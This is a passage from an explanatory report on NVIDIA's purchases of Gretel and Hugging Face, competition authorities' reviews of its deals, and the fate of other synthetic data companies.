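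Gretel's tools are much less of a worry than Hugging Face. If NVIDIA started to favour its own chips in Data Designer, someone else could take the existing code and develop it without NVIDIA. Hugging Face would be harder to copy because its value comes from the millions of people who already use it.

NVIDIA says its platforms will stay open. Huang promised that Hugging Face would keep supporting models from every developer and chips from every maker, and that "NVIDIA compute will not be required". He also argued that open models spread control of AI among more companies and institutions. Roman Stanek, chief executive of the software company GoodData.AI, told Deutscher that the purchase had less to do with NVIDIA consolidating AI than with a shift towards smaller, specialised models.

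Data Designer is some evidence that NVIDIA means it, since the company made Gretel's main product more open than Gretel had. Safe Synthesizer is a minor counterexample. But a platform can be open to everyone and still favour its owner, and Huang's post doesn't rule this out. For example, NVIDIA could recommend Nemotron first or add new features for its own chips months before adding them for other companies' chips.

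Huang is also no longer there to keep the promise. On 12 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that he had resigned with immediate effect and that Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, would be interim chief executive. The board said it expected the company's commitments to customers to continue, but a future chief executive could change the policy unless a competition authority makes it a binding condition of the deal.

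### What competition authorities have done

Authorities have looked closely at several of NVIDIA's deals but do not appear to have blocked any in the table. The Run:ai purchase received the most complete review. Run:ai's sales were too small to trigger an automatic EU review, but Italy used its power to call in smaller deals and passed the case to the European Commission. According to the news site Verdict, the review began in October 2024, and the Commission approved the purchase without conditions that December. It found that NVIDIA probably dominated the market for data-centre GPUs but that customers had alternatives to Run:ai's software.

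A similar review of Gretel would probably have ended the same way, since customers could use other synthetic data companies or free software.

The US Justice Department has been investigating NVIDIA since Joe Biden was president. The investigation covers NVIDIA's acquisitions, its stakes in other companies, and whether it has pressured chip buyers. France is also conducting an antitrust investigation of the company. In October 2026, Reuters reported that Justice Department officials were asking whether buying Hugging Face would let NVIDIA "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it against rivals. EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026) notes that CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry but not the specific questions.

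The Justice Department has not accused NVIDIA of breaking the law over Hugging Face. It declined to comment on the inquiry but told Reuters that it would "continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). NVIDIA expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

The US rules on notifying mergers cover purchases of shares or assets. An exclusive licence can count as buying an asset, but a non-exclusive one usually doesn't, and neither does hiring people. NVIDIA's licences from Groq and Poolside are both non-exclusive, so it could obtain much of what it wanted from each company without the waiting period that a purchase would normally involve.

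The New York Times reported in September 2026 that the Justice Department was investigating whether NVIDIA had structured the Groq deal to avoid a review. A spokesman for NVIDIA replied that the deal showed "the American system working as designed". Groq still exists as a separate company, which supports NVIDIA's position, but its chief executive and chief operating officer both left for NVIDIA, so it may be a much weaker competitor. The department can still challenge a deal that did not require notification. The Financial Times reported that hiring Reflection's staff and licensing its technology might avoid a long review, so the department's decision on Groq will matter for Reflection too.

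### What became of other synthetic data companies?

Larger companies had begun buying synthetic data technology before NVIDIA bought Gretel. In November 2024 the analytics company SAS acquired the main software of Hazy, a British startup that made synthetic data for banks and other businesses. MOSTLY AI, an Austrian company that also specialised in synthetic versions of private tables, made its generator open source in early 2025.

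Less public information is available about SynthLabs, Synthetaic and Clearbox AI, the three rivals that Goldman named in 2024. All three were private companies, and none seems to have announced a sale as large as Gretel's. They could be growing steadily or struggling.

Any data supplier risks losing customers when a large AI company buys into it. In June 2025, Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a data company that relied mostly on human workers, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta. Google, a major Scale customer, reportedly planned to stop using the company because it did not want a rival to learn about its work. Google had also been one of Gretel's partners, and it competes with NVIDIA in AI chips. By publishing Gretel's tools, NVIDIA reduces this risk, because companies can run the software on their own machines without showing NVIDIA their data.

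NVIDIA's free tools make it harder for the remaining startups to charge for generating data, but those startups can use Data Designer's code in their own products. They can also sell what NVIDIA doesn't provide, such as a version of Safe Synthesizer for other chips or thorough test attacks on a hospital's synthetic table before the hospital shares it with outsiders.
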